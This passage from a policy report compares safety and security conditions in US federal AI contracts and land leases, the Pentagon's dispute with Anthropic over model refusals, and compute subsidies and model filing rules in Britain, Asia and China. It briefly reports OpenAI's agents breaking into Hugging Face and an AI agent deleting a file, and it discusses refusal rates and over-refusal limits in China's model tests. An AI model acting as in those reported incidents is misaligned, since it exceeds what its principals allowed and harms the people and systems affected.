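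Government scientists and security staff sometimes need answers that a vendor would withhold from the public. For example, closed models refused to help Hugging Face investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents. But a filter limits what a thief can do with a stolen government login. The commentary on Mondaq adds that vendors make models refuse some questions on subjects where they know the models are unreliable. Removing those refusals could make the answers less truthful, which would violate one of the unbiased AI principles.

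The draft let an agency and a vendor agree to change the licence and the ban on refusals for a particular order, but not the unbiased AI principles. This would have helped a company whose model the agency badly wanted, but a start-up competing for its first federal contract would have had little chance of negotiating such a change.

| | March draft | June draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts covered | Any contract for AI capabilities | Those in which a language model processes government data, with some exceptions | Those in which a language model is a material feature and government data goes into it or comes out of it |
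| Foreign AI | Prohibited | Allowed, but vendors must use US systems as much as possible | As in June, with some relief for fully open models |
| Neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to follow the principles | A duty to ensure that the model follows them | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |
| Conflict with the vendor's own terms | The clause prevails | The clause prevails | The clause prevails |
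| Government's right to suspend use | Until the vendor fixes performance problems | Until the vendor fixes performance problems | At any time |
| Vendor's liability for decommissioning costs | No cap | A cap, and a chance to fix the problem first | At most 25 percent of the order |

Companies and their trade groups won many of these changes. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still objected to the June draft, partly because it might exclude open-source AI. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, welcomed the narrower licence but called some duties on developers of open-weight models unworkable. A developer that publishes its weights may never learn that a contractor is using them, and in that case it cannot report incidents to the contractor's customer.

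### What remains of the ban on refusals

GSA had dropped the broadest part of the March licence by June. Crowell & Moring report that the June draft limited government use to the purposes in each contract and to the product's commercially available features. Their detailed comparison of the two drafts does not mention the ban on refusals. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) quotes several terms of the final text but does not mention the ban either. The ban is probably gone, since vendors would likely have attacked it again if it had survived, but neither source confirms this.

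The final clause still overrides a vendor's conflicting terms, according to Mondaq's (2026) comparison with the June version. If the clause no longer bans refusals, a vendor's ordinary safety filter does not conflict with it. But an agency that dislikes the filter could ask for wider use in an individual contract, or suspend the system without giving a performance reason.

Some pressure over ideology also remains. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) reports that civil liberties groups and a procurement scholar welcome the removal of most of the language on unbiased AI. But the government may still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content", and the Electronic Frontier Foundation's legal director says she does not know exactly what that means.

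A few of the final terms would be useful in a safety condition. The vendor must tell the government within seven days about a material change that weakens the model's safety guardrails, and within 72 hours about a security incident that may affect government data. According to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, a system that works through intermediate steps must provide the government with a summary of the steps that it records. The summary need not explain the model's internal reasoning, but it would help an agency find out why an AI agent had deleted a file, for example.

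The government can also test the model for safety at any time. These tests could include hacking or biology questions, but the clause doesn't require an agency to run tests or act on the results. The March draft limited the tests to the version that government staff used, with its safeguards on. Such tests can miss what a thief could do with the weights after removing the safeguards. They also come after the developer has finished the model and probably sold it to other customers.

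No published account of the clause describes a duty to protect the developer's model weights. The clause protects government data, which a vendor must keep on agreed premises or on a cloud service with FedRAMP approval. A model that runs on such a service gets some protection from the same locks and access controls, but these don't cover the developer's other copies of the weights, including the ones its researchers use. The March draft would have protected somewhat more, because it required a vendor to treat any model it customised for the government as confidential and delete it when the contract ended.

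GSA also decided that a prime contractor, the company that signs the contract with the government, must pass the clause on to subcontractors only if they handle government data. Nvidia had argued for this approach, which is sensible for protecting data. But a company that trains and publishes an open-weight model never handles the data, so the clause places no duties on it, even though only that company could have tested the model before release.

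### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon had demanded "any lawful use" terms from Anthropic before GSA proposed them for everyone. Anthropic held a $200 million contract with the department and was the first frontier company to run its models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises the company's account of the dispute. The department began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government, then insisted in September that the model be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

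On 27 February 2026 President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. In early March Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. The Defense Department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and prohibited contractors from using them in work for the department. GSA's draft clause appeared the same week.

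Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts, with opposite results. On 27 August a federal court in California struck down the designation made under a defence procurement law that concerns sabotage by an "adversary". It found that Anthropic's good-faith enforcement of its contract terms did not fit that description. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the court also considered the designation unconstitutional retaliation for the company's public statements about AI.

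On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. That designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers the risk that any person may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority held that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. The judges had "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions" (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026), but held that its motives were irrelevant under this law. They found no link between Anthropic's public statements and the designation.

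Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should have a hostile or deceptive meaning, like the words around it. Otherwise the government could label any contractor a supply-chain risk for enforcing a lawful restriction officials disliked. National Law Review gives the example of a software company that can cut off customers who don't pay. On the majority's reading, even that ability could make the company a supply-chain risk.

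The designation that the appeals court upheld does not exclude Anthropic from the whole federal government. It remains in force even though, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, the California court made its own ruling permanent. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the company asked for a rehearing by the full appeals court on 13 October and that the Trump administration urged the court to refuse on 18 November. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November. Such requests rarely succeed, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks this one probably will, because the court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

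The Pentagon has a serious practical concern that a supplier could decide during an operation which orders a model will carry out when a commander is relying on it. Governments that fund AI developers at home have a similar worry about foreign suppliers. However, the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. The court relied instead on the company's role in training the model and its theoretical ability to supply updates. The Pentagon could also have addressed much of its concern by ending the contract and buying from another supplier, without telling its contractors what they may use.

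The dispute shows that a buyer can use its contracts to remove a developer's restrictions as well as to demand them. Suppose a British start-up accepts an award on condition that its model refuses to help with certain kinds of surveillance, and then wants to sell to the Pentagon. It could not honour both agreements unless the British ministry allowed a separate version for approved governments. The ministry should therefore decide in advance whether to allow such versions, and require the start-up to notify it if another customer asks for a safeguard to be weakened.

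Even without a conflict, GSA's final clause requires a vendor to disclose whether anyone has modified the model to comply with a foreign government's requirements. The British start-up would have to report the safeguard to its American customer, and an official could choose another supplier because of it.

### What a new entrant can count on

Some federal terms have been fairly stable. Under both presidents, agencies have had to test high-stakes systems, and all three versions of GSA's clause give vendors 72 hours to report a security incident. A start-up can reasonably invest in good logs, separate storage for government data and a procedure for reporting incidents, which other customers are likely to want too.

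The terms on the model itself have changed much more. A start-up that began preparing for federal sales in late 2024 would have planned for adversarial tests and training-data disclosures. By summer 2025, it would have been preparing to demonstrate ideological neutrality instead. GSA then published three versions of one clause in less than seven months. The final text is a class deviation, which lets GSA use it before completing a formal regulation. GSA still plans to take public comments and write that regulation, so the terms may change again.

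These changes make procurement less effective at improving safety. A start-up has good reason to delay a two-year security upgrade if the next memorandum may drop the requirement after one year. Congress could make a requirement last longer by writing it into law, as it did with the CHIPS guardrails that still applied after Intel's award was rewritten.

Federal sales can be valuable, but mostly for companies that are already large. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic forms new security council to help secure AI's place in government* reports that Anthropic won its $200 million contract alongside Google, OpenAI and xAI. The contract is worth about 77 times as much as the largest British award of computing time. Only xAI was a recent entrant among the four companies. Anthropic also offered its government model to federal agencies for $1. If serving one agency costs $500,000 a year, a large company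 can treat the loss as marketing, while a start-up may have to pay it out of its training budget.

A start-up could instead sell its model through an established contractor. But Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) warns that contractors may be held responsible for models they don't control. Contractors can show that they chose a supplier carefully by collecting its declarations, audits and FedRAMP documents. A large developer already has most of these, while a start-up may have only the declaration. A cautious contractor would therefore probably choose the large developer, even if the start-up's model were equally safe.

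Goodman thought the 2025 memorandum might help new entrants because it favoured open weights and products that agencies could easily replace. GSA's final clause only partly supports that hope. Prime contractors need not pass the terms on foreign control down to fully open models, which have public weights, code and training data. The law firm Wiley writes in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* that GSA defines models with public weights but private code and data as a separate category, and Will reports that these do not get the same exemption. A start-up that adapted an Alibaba model would therefore have more trouble than one that adapted Meta's Llama.

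The designation applied to Anthropic could do much more harm to a small company. The appeals court noted that Anthropic's valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion since its exclusion, so losing a $200 million contract did it little visible harm. Suppose a start-up has annual sales of $10 million, including $2 million from the Pentagon and $6 million from defence contractors. The same designation would cost it the $2 million at once. Some of the contractors might also stop using its model altogether to avoid working out which uses were still legal, so up to 80 percent of its sales would be at risk. The start-up would therefore find it much harder than Anthropic to refuse a demand to remove a safeguard.

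## What existing public compute, land and investment programmes require

A lease on public land can affect a developer before anyone has built the data centre where it will train its model, whereas federal purchasing terms affect it when it sells a model to the government. President Biden used leases this way in Executive Order 14141, signed on 14 January 2025, six days before he left office. The order's terms covered stolen model weights and dangerous models, which makes it the closest precedent for a safety condition on support for frontier AI.

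### The January 2025 order on federal land

Biden directed the Defense and Energy departments each to look for at least three sites and, by 30 June 2025, to choose companies to build data centres on them. The companies would aim to have the data centres running at full capacity by the end of 2027. They would get land, faster permits and help with connecting to the grid, but no money. According to the White House's *President Biden Issues Executive Order to Advance U.S. Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), they would pay the full cost of the data centres and of enough new clean power to run them. They would also pay market rent.

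The Federal Register's *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025) sets out lease terms that would require each leaseholder to follow technical standards for cyber, physical and supply-chain security. These standards would protect all model weights developed, used or stored at the site, whether they belonged to the main tenant or to a start-up renting a few racks. Read literally, they would also cover a copy that a researcher later took to the company's own office, because the model was developed at the site. GSA's purchasing clause does not protect such copies.

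The Commerce Department would choose the standards through NIST and its AI Safety Institute (now CAISI), after consulting defence, energy and intelligence officials. The order did not set a security level or list any controls, so protection depended on the standards Commerce chose. It also called for the institute to write new security guidelines for frontier training.

The Defense Department also had a year to write separate rules for protecting the computing hardware on its sites. These had to meet FedRAMP's high-impact standards and include "appropriate penalties". The Energy Department would impose much the same rules on its own sites. Penalties appear nowhere else in the leasing terms. The FedRAMP standards would have been a reasonable start, but not enough against the most sophisticated attackers.

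A company that owned or ran a frontier data centre would also have to sign a memorandum of understanding with Commerce. The memorandum would "facilitate collaborative research and evaluations" on models that anyone developed, modified, ran or stored at the site, in order to assess national-security and other significant risks. This is close to a requirement for dangerous-capability evaluations, but it has several gaps:

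- The order set no deadline for a test, so a developer could release its model first.
- It set no threshold for a bad result and gave Commerce no power to stop a release.
- The signatory would be the data centre's owner or operator. If a cloud company ran the centre and a start-up trained a model there, the cloud company could let testers examine the model only if its contract with the start-up allowed it.

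The departments would have had to fill these gaps in the leases. They could also weaken the terms, because they had to include each term only as far as they considered it consistent with their legal powers and with national defence, national security or the public interest.

Leaseholders would have to report who was investing in the data centre and in the models it ran, and limit the involvement of anyone the departments considered a security risk. They would also take part in regular government assessments of the models' national-security implications and, where appropriate, commit to offering the models to the government for national-security uses. A developer might worry that the government, as a powerful customer, would also use these assessments to evaluate the models for purchase.

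The order covered data centres that could train a model roughly as good as the best of its time. Unlike a threshold set at a fixed number of operations, this definition doesn't go out of date as training gets cheaper. But it is harder to apply, because a company planning a data centre in 2025 can't know how good the best model will be in 2027.

### What the order offered smaller developers

The two departments had to select at least one proposal from a consortium of two or more small or medium-sized organisations, if they received a qualified one and judged it to be in the public interest. They would help such organisations apply, consult the attorney general about competition, and consider whether an applicant had already won another site.

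The reserved place was worth less than it sounded, because the consortium would still have to pay for everything. A one-gigawatt data centre costs nearly $40 billion, so two companies with $500 million each could pay for about 2.5 percent of one. They would need a very rich backer, who would probably want control.

Another provision, which would have helped a typical start-up more, required operators of frontier data centres to plan how to offer computing power to start-ups and small firms on non-discriminatory terms. A start-up could then have trained its model behind the site's security without building its own, much as in the shared facility described earlier. However, operators had to offer only capacity they had not dedicated to frontier training or otherwise allocated, which might have been very little when chips were scarce.

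### How the July 2025 order removed these terms

President Trump revoked the Biden order on 23 July 2025, in one sentence of the Federal Register's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) says the order would have burdened data centres with "pages of DEI and climate requirements". The clean-power duty was a climate requirement, but the revocation also removed the terms on model weights and evaluations, which concerned neither DEI nor climate.

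Trump's order still offers federal land, but it leaves the lease terms to the departments and imposes no duty to protect weights or test models. Leases on military bases are subject to "security and force protection considerations", which concern the base rather than the models. The order also removed the place reserved for smaller organisations. A project now qualifies for help if its sponsor commits at least $500 million, it adds more than 100 megawatts of demand, it protects national security, or one of four departments chooses it. On the Institute for Progress's figures, 100 megawatts would run about 143,000 H100s. A start-up with 1,000 chips would have to persuade officials to make a special case for it.

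The January terms apparently never took effect in a lease. The departments were supposed to invite proposals by 31 March 2025, but in April the U.S. Department of Energy only asked for information about possible sites, in a notice that was expressly not a solicitation. The department's *Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects* (2025) describes an invitation for Idaho National Laboratory, dated 8 September, as the first under President Trump. The January order had been revoked 47 days earlier. There is no public sign of a Defense Department lease on the January terms either, though this is weaker evidence that none was signed.

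### What the Energy Department asks of leaseholders now

By November 2025 the Energy Department had invited proposals for four sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, South Carolina and Kentucky. Perkins Coie's *Department of Energy Solicits Proposals for AI Data Centers and Co-located Power* explains that the solicitations follow a similar pattern, in which companies lease the land as it is and pay to build, run and eventually remove the project.

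The Tennessee invitation, the U.S. Department of Energy's *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025), is open only to companies organised under US law with majority domestic ownership and control. Each applicant must certify that no participant is an "entity of concern", a category that includes companies on several US lists of Chinese military firms and sanctioned organisations. Applicants must also disclose their foreign connections and report any change within 15 business days for as long as the lease lasts. The department may end the lease, without appeal, if it finds a serious risk of foreign influence that the company can't reduce.

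The general lease requirements don't oblige a leaseholder to protect model weights or let the government test a model. Officials warn that the list is not exhaustive, so a signed lease may add such terms. They have also said that the return to the government and the applicant's finances matter most when they choose between proposals. The federal acquisition rules don't govern the lease because it is a property deal rather than a purchase. GSA's new AI clause would therefore bind a leaseholder only if the company also sold AI to the government.

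The department could still use some of its powers for safety. It can enter the property at reasonable times, set security requirements for construction and development, and refuse a sublease for any justifiable reason. An official could make approval of a sublease conditional on the tenant agreeing to SL3 protection and a test by CAISI. This would not work for an AI developer that bought computing time as a cloud service, because there would be no sublease to approve.

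That loophole matters because the companies building on these sites are mostly landlords. The department chose the investment firm Brookfield to develop and run a 1.8-gigawatt campus at Paducah, Kentucky. Brookfield was still discussing the space with possible users in July 2026, according to WTOP News' *Federal government to turn a Kentucky uranium plant into an AI data* (2026). If officials want security terms that bind those users, they should put the terms in Brookfield's lease before Brookfield signs any users. The campus will be fully built in 2032, according to POWER's *Brookfield, NextEra to Develop $100B Data Center Campus at DOE's Paducah Site*, so the lease will have to cover models far more capable than today's.

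The other sites are less advanced or follow different rules:

- In South Carolina, the department's nuclear security agency has picked the engineering company Amentum to negotiate a lease, as the National Nuclear Security Administration's *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center and Energy Project* (2026) announced. MeriTalk's *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center Project* adds that the lease still depends on safety and security reviews. At a former nuclear weapons site, these might never touch on what an AI model can do.
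- In Tennessee, the department is not accepting the proposals it requested, according to Pounds, in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*.
- In Ohio, which was not one of the four sites, a consortium led by Japan's SoftBank is a partner in a planned 10-gigawatt data centre, as Rigzone's *DOE, Private Partners Launch $100B Data Center Project in Kentucky* reports. The Tennessee rules would have barred a foreign company from applying, so even the terms on nationality vary from one deal to the next.

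### Britain's Sovereign AI fund

The British government launched its £500 million Sovereign AI fund on 16 April 2026. Its first equity investment went to Callosum, which makes software that lets different chips and models work together. Six other start-ups received time on public supercomputers, as Computer Weekly's *UK’s Sovereign AI supports supercomputing and drug discovery AI startups* reports. The government was discussing computing time with about 30 more.

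The UK Sovereign AI Fund offers capital, computing time, fast visas, access to national datasets, and awards and contracts of up to £10 million. Neither the published offer nor Computer Weekly's account of the launch includes any safety or security duty for recipients, though the fund's contracts may contain some. The computing time comes from the AI Research Resource, a group of public supercomputers that may have its own rules for users, but neither source describes any.

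"Trust, Safety & Assurance" is one of the fund's five priority sectors for investment, alongside foundation models and health. Funding a company that tests AI systems may well improve safety in general, but it places no duty on a company in the same portfolio that trains a model.

Most of the first recipients probably don't need strict conditions yet. Doubleword, for instance, works on infrastructure for running models, and Odyssey works on simulated worlds. But the group also includes developers of biological models and of coding agents for defence, fields close to the dangers that capability tests are meant to detect. A short test before release would be a modest request of these developers, especially since Britain already has UK AISI to run it.

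The fund has also agreed rights of first refusal with some of the start-ups that received computing time. Such a right normally lets its holder buy shares on the terms another investor has offered. If a private investor agreed to put £5 million into a start-up, the fund could make the same investment instead.

A right to match a private investor's offer does not include a right to add conditions to it, so a start-up could object to a security audit that was not part of the investor's terms. When it first awards the computing time, the fund would therefore have to reserve the right to add safety terms later. The start-up has more to gain from agreeing at that point, because the chips are free and it may not have found an investor yet.

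### The European Union, South Korea, India, Japan and Canada

Davies and Vipra sort public computing programmes into four types, in which the state runs general-purpose supercomputers, runs machines built for AI, supports a network of smaller facilities, or pays part of users' bills with commercial providers. Safety conditions are easier to enforce where the state runs the machines itself.

This classification covers how the programmes deliver computing power but not what their contracts require. For the five programmes below, it is easier to find out what the terms on nationality and origin are than whether there are any safety terms.

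The European Union's AI Factories give start-ups, small firms and researchers access to public supercomputers and technical help. The supercomputers' operators can control accounts and keep logs, so they already have the practical means to enforce a condition. The planned gigafactories would be several times larger, with around 100,000 advanced chips each. The EU also plans a Sovereign Tech Equity Fund. If the fund sets safety terms before its first investment, every company will know them when applying, and the fund won't have to renegotiate earlier agreements.

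South Korea runs a competition to build national foundation models. The science ministry chose five teams in August 2025, gave them chips and other support, and planned to eliminate teams in stages. In January 2026 it dropped Naver Cloud, whose model used a component with weights from Alibaba's Qwen. The ministry decided that the model did not meet its standard for independent development. SK Telecom's consortium, which built A.X K1, advanced to the next stage.

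The Korean condition concerned the model's origin, not its safety. Training a component from scratch does not make a model harder to steal or less useful to hackers. But the case shows that a ministry can set a technical requirement, have experts examine the finished model, and end support for a large company that fails. A ministry could require developers to pass a dangerous-capability evaluation in the same way.

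India, Japan and Canada lower the price of computing power. The IndiaAI Mission subsidises access to chips owned by private providers and supports start-ups that build models for Indian languages. Japan's GENIAC programme pays part of foundation model developers' computing costs. Canada's AI Compute Access Fund helps smaller companies pay for cloud computing, and covers a larger share of the bill if the chips are in Canada, which keeps more of the spending and data in the country. The government could also pay a larger share for companies that choose a provider with SL3 protection.

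### The programmes compared

| Programme | Support | Recipients | Safety or security terms | Who checks | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal land, January 2025 order (revoked) | Land and faster permits | Builders and operators of frontier data centres | Security standards that cover model weights; an agreement on model evaluations | Commerce for evaluations; Defense and Energy for the leases | Penalties for breaking hardware rules, left to later regulations |
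| US federal land, Tennessee invitation of 2025 | Land | US-owned data centre and energy companies | Site security rules; none found on weights or model tests | Energy Department | Exclusion or loss of the lease |
| UK Sovereign AI fund | Up to a million GPU hours; £1 million to £10 million of equity | British start-ups | None found in the published offer | Not established | Not established |
| EU AI Factories | Time on public supercomputers | Start-ups, small firms and researchers | Not established for the programme; the EU AI Act applies separately | European Commission, under the Act | Fines, under the Act |
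| South Korean model competition | Chips and other support | Korean teams | Not established; the model must be independently built | Experts for the science ministry | Elimination |
| IndiaAI, Japan's GENIAC and Canada's access fund | Cheaper computing power | Start-ups and other domestic developers | Not established | Not established | Not established |

"None found" applies only to the documents named in this section. "Not established" means that those documents do not settle whether a term exists.

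Terms on nationality, ownership and data location address different risks from terms on theft and dangerous capabilities. A start-up that is entirely British-owned and keeps all its data in the UK can still leave its model weights on a laptop or train a model that helps with cyberattacks.

The two kinds of terms overlap in one area, investor access. An investor with a board seat may be able to demand technical information or place staff in the company, so an ownership check blocks one way of stealing the weights. RAND includes investor vetting among its SL4 measures for this reason. But the check doesn't protect against stolen passwords, careless employees or weaknesses in the start-up's software. If a start-up faces a 10 percent annual risk of theft and ownership accounts for a tenth of that risk, even a perfect ownership check leaves a risk of about 9 percent.

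### Why the terms favour ownership over safety

These programmes mostly exist to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers, so officials ask who owns a company and where it keeps its data. They can answer those questions from a share register and an address, whereas finding out whether a model is dangerous requires specialists, who are scarce. In many cases, leaving out safety and security checks on models does little harm, because a company that makes software for scheduling chips, for example, has no powerful model to protect.

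Competition between governments probably plays a part too. The British fund tells founders that it will match private investors' terms, and the government promises visa decisions within a working day. Technology secretary Liz Kendall said that founders would "never have to choose between your ambition and your home". A ministry trying to attract founders this way will hesitate to add an audit that another country might not require. This is an inference, since none of the programme documents gives competition as a reason.

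The pressure is limited by the cost of moving. If two governments each offer a start-up computing time worth $2.6 million, and one requires a $300,000 audit, the start-up saves $300,000 by choosing the other, which isn't worthwhile if moving the company costs $500,000. But a start-up may be able to use foreign chips over the internet without moving anyone, and then even a cheap condition could drive it away. A nationality term requiring recipients to be based in the country makes this harder, so it can give a government more freedom to set a safety term. Governments could also agree on a common minimum, such as SL2 protection and a test before release, so that none of them loses applicants by requiring it.

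Some governments may also expect general law to cover safety and security. The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate their models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can add others. Above that threshold, repeating these duties in an access contract would add little except a faster sanction, because an operator can suspend an account long before a regulator imposes a fine.

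Most recipients of public computing time will be below the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. A developer needs about 7 million GPU hours to reach it, on the earlier assumption about chip speed. The largest British award would provide a seventh of that, and the training run for A.X K1 would come to between a quarter and two fifths of it. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold for safety duties ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations.

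A high threshold is sensible in a law that binds every company, including those that get nothing from the state. A programme that provides a million GPU hours can require more, because recipients choose to apply and get something in return. If it sets no security conditions, a start-up may have no duty to secure its weights until its training runs are several times larger. By then it may have trained several models worth stealing and got into the habit of storing them carelessly. It may also have found private investors and no longer need public compute.

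## Compute vouchers and model filing in China

Many Chinese cities pay part of AI developers' computing bills through compute vouchers. Separately, a developer that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public usually has to file it with the national internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). In 2026 Beijing required voucher applicants to prove that they had filed or registered a model.

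### How cities pay computing bills

A compute voucher usually works as a refund. The company rents AI chips, pays the bill and later claims the city's share. One million yuan is about $143,000 at 7 yuan to the dollar.

| Place | Share of the bill | Most that one recipient can get | Total budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, 2025 | Up to 20% | 30 million yuan | Not stated |
| Beijing, 2026 | Up to 10%, 20% or 50% | 300,000 to 30 million yuan | Not stated |
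| Beijing E-Town, a development zone, late 2025 | Up to 30% | 20 million yuan a year | 100 million yuan a year |
| Shanghai, 2025 | Up to 30%, or 100% for some young companies | Not stated | 600 million yuan |
| Shenzhen | Up to 50%, or 60% for start-ups | Not stated | 500 million yuan a year |
| Zhuhai | 50% | 10 million yuan | 500 million yuan |
| Wenzhou, 2025 | Up to 30% for Chinese-controlled computing, 10% for other | 500,000 yuan a year | Not stated |
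| Langfang, 2026 draft | 50% | 1 million yuan a year | 10 million yuan a year |

The E-Town figures come from the zone's *Compute Voucher Guide* for the second half of 2025. The Shanghai figures come from the city's *Measures to Further Expand AI Applications* (2025), and the Wenzhou figures from that city's *Policy Measures to Accelerate AI Innovation* (2025). *China's Zhuhai backs new tech company*, in the South China Morning Post, describes the Zhuhai scheme. News Minimalist's *Chinese cities launch subsidies to enhance access to AI computing power* summarises the South China Morning Post's reporting on Shenzhen, and Shanghai Metals Market (2026) reports Langfang's draft.

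Beijing's *Compute Voucher Application Guide* for 2025 favoured large users. A company training a large model could apply only if its project's computing bill came to at least 80 million yuan, or about $11 million. The city's 2026 guide divides applicants into four groups instead:

- Research institutes working on subjects such as robotics and AI agents can claim up to 50 percent of their bill, with a limit of 30 million yuan.
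- Companies with priority industrial projects can claim up to 20 percent, with a limit of 5 million yuan, if their computing contracts total at least 20 million.
- Open-source projects can get up to 20 percent, with a limit of 1 million yuan.
- Companies with a model or agent newly filed or registered since 1 January 2026 can claim up to 10 percent, with a limit of 300,000 yuan.

The highest limit is worth about $4.3 million, more than the largest British award of computing time. But a company in the last group with a 3-million-yuan bill gets back only 300,000 yuan.

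All applicants in Beijing must rent compute from a provider they have no ties to, which makes it harder to invent a contract and collect the subsidy. They submit the contract, invoices and records of the chips they used. Applicants who break their signed commitments, including one to submit accurate documents, must repay the whole subsidy within six months of the city's demand. The guide also excludes hardware that national authorities have declared a security risk or advised against using, which is a security condition on the chips rather than the model weights.

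Shanghai checks in more detail how recipients use the computing power. The city's 2026 notice sets four application rounds a year and includes templates for an auditor's report and a log of training jobs. The sample log covers 128 chips rented for 90 days and records each job's start and end to the second. Inspectors can pick any entry and ask to see the original computer log. The same records could show when a developer started a large training run, but Shanghai uses them to check billing. The notice does not require applicants to file a model or test it for dangerous capabilities.

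Beijing introduced another voucher in September 2026 for small technology companies and start-up teams. According to Beijing Youth Daily (2026), it covers up to 25 percent of a computing contract, with an annual limit of 200,000 yuan, or 500,000 yuan for companies in recognised incubators. The chip provider claims the money from the city, so the start-up should need less cash up front.

### Which services have to file

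China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers to file any service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this covers most chatbots open to the Chinese public. The measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A start-up can therefore train a powerful model without filing it, as long as it keeps the model in-house or sells it only abroad.

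According to Guangzhou's official filing guide, a provider applies to the provincial internet office, which passes the application to the CAC. The application normally includes a safety assessment, the service agreement, the rules for labelling data, the list of blocked keywords and the test questions. A company that builds a public service on someone else's filed model only has to register it with the local office.

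By 31 October 2026 the authorities had accepted 1,245 filings and 955 registrations, according to the CAC's notice for September and October 2026. ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) cautions that these totals count services and applications, so they do not show how many models or companies exist. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) reports that the CAC accepted 133 filings in September and October, compared with 48 in January and February. Once a service is live, its provider must display the model's name and its filing or registration number.

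### What the standard tests

Developers can assess their own services for filing or hire someone else to do it, but the Financial Times reported in 2024 that officials also tested models' answers.

The assessment follows a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has published a translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The standard covers training data, the model and the provider's safety measures. The Chinese original labels the annexes on risks and assessment methods as reference material. The "T" in the standard's number means it is recommended rather than compulsory, but a developer that needs the CAC's approval still has good reason to follow it.

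The figures in the table come from TC260-003, a technical document that the same standards committee published in February 2024. The national standard may have changed some of them, so a company filing now would need to check the standard's annex.

| What the assessor examines | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
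| Answers to general test questions | 1,000, from a bank of at least 2,000 | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | At most 5% refused |

The last test allows only 15 refusals in 300 questions, so a developer can't pass by making its model refuse every sensitive question. The developer also needs a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords, and must not use a data source if more than 5 percent of a sample from it is illegal or harmful.

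TC260-003 lists 31 risks in five groups: violations of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in services such as medical advice. The first group includes terrorism and pornography as well as calls to overthrow the state.

The pass marks make sense for offensive or inaccurate content, where one bad answer in ten may do limited damage, but they would be far too low for weapons, because someone trying to make a biological weapon could keep asking until the model gave a useful answer.

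### Where money depends on filing

Beijing's 2026 compute voucher guide has the clearest link between vouchers and model filing. Its list of documents states that companies "must provide documentary proof of model filing or registration" (in translation). The guide also requires filing or registration for entry to the group that can claim 10 percent.

The condition has a large gap because, for the other groups, the guide doesn't say that the filed model has to be the one the company trains on the subsidised chips. If a start-up filed a customer-service chatbot in 2025 and then trained a hacking agent as part of a priority project, a literal reading of the clause would let the start-up use the chatbot's filing to claim the subsidy.

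The reward for filing is also small. A start-up with a newly filed model and a 2 million yuan bill can claim up to 200,000 yuan. If it belongs to a recognised incubator and rents from an approved provider, it could use up to 500,000 yuan in vouchers that Beijing introduced in September. Beijing Youth Daily's report on the vouchers mentions no filing requirement.

Some local governments pay a bonus for filing itself. Under its December 2025 software policy, Chongqing gives a company 500,000 yuan for completing its first CAC filing of a generative model. Guangzhou's Haizhu district pays up to 1 million yuan for a first filing, according to Laoyaoba, a Chinese technology news site. If a company with a filed model sets up a wholly owned subsidiary there, the district may also pay up to 60 percent of the subsidiary's office rent.

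Model vouchers, which subsidise customers that use another company's model, give developers a stronger incentive to file because they affect sales. Beijing's model voucher guide, for projects from September 2024, required the model to have a CAC filing and covered up to half the cost of using it over the internet. E-Town's *Model Voucher Guide* for the first half of 2026 sets the same requirement and pays up to 50 percent, with a limit of 5 million yuan. E-Town's 2025 guide had only asked for filing details, "if any".

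If a factory spends 1 million yuan on a filed model, E-Town may refund 500,000. A competitor with an unfiled model would have to halve its price to match. The Interim Measures may not require a developer that sells only to factories to file its model, but the vouchers can give it a reason to.

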